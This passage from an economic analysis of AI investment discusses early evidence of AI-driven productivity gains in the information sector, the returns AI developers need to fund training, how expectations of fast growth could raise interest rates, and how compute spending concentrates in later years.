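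The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software companies, which were among the first to use AI heavily. The timing is consistent with AI causing the growth but does not prove it.

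Evidence on business returns is weaker. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on calls with investors, although AI's effect on productivity is not clear in national data. Executives also have good reason to tell investors that their AI spending is working. AI developers' growing revenue is firmer evidence that customers find AI useful, since they keep paying for more of it.

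Small national effects are not surprising at this stage, since most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. If a tenth of the country's work became 20% more productive, national productivity would get a one-time increase of only about 2%. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting gains eventually, with most of the transition still to come. But so far the data show no sign of the tenfold acceleration in growth that the models describe.

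### Paying before the benefits arrive

A developer has to pay for training before it can sell the model, and the wider economic benefits take longer because businesses must first learn to use it. In *GATE*, the largest investments come before AI has produced much of value. Compute spending can exceed 10% of world output because the planner knows that automation will repay it. Real investors have to decide how long to wait without knowing whether they will be repaid.

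If a developer wants to pay for new training entirely from the income of older models, the return it needs depends on how fast training costs grow and how long each model takes to earn its income. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year and the income takes a year to arrive, every dollar spent on training must bring in $2.40 after the cost of serving customers. This rises to $5.80 with a two-year delay and $13.80 with a three-year delay. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a three-year delay would require $43. If models earn less than this, outside investors have to cover the difference.

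Expectations of fast growth could make borrowing more expensive. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher interest. In standard growth models, the interest rate rises by about one percentage point for each point of growth in consumption per person, and by more if people strongly prefer steady consumption. Growth of 30% a year would then imply interest rates above 30%. Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip lease would require yearly payments of about $8.2 billion at 6% interest and about $14.2 billion at 30%. A developer that borrowed at a fixed rate before expectations changed would avoid the increase on that loan, but would pay the higher rate when it borrowed for new clusters.

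Faster growth also helps less if it starts late. A training cost that starts at $1.5 billion and rises 2.4-fold a year would reach 1% of US output after 8.7 years if the economy grew by 30% a year from the start, but after 7.6 years if it grew by 3% a year for the first three years and 30% a year after that.

Most of the spending would come at the end of the wait. A company that spends $15 billion on research compute in 2026 and multiplies that by 2.4 each year would spend about $2 trillion by the end of 2031, almost 60% of it in the last year. If the expected boom had not arrived by then, continuing for one more year would cost another $2.9 trillion. That is nearly fourteen times the cash Anthropic had after its share sale, so investors would have to be very confident that the delay was temporary.
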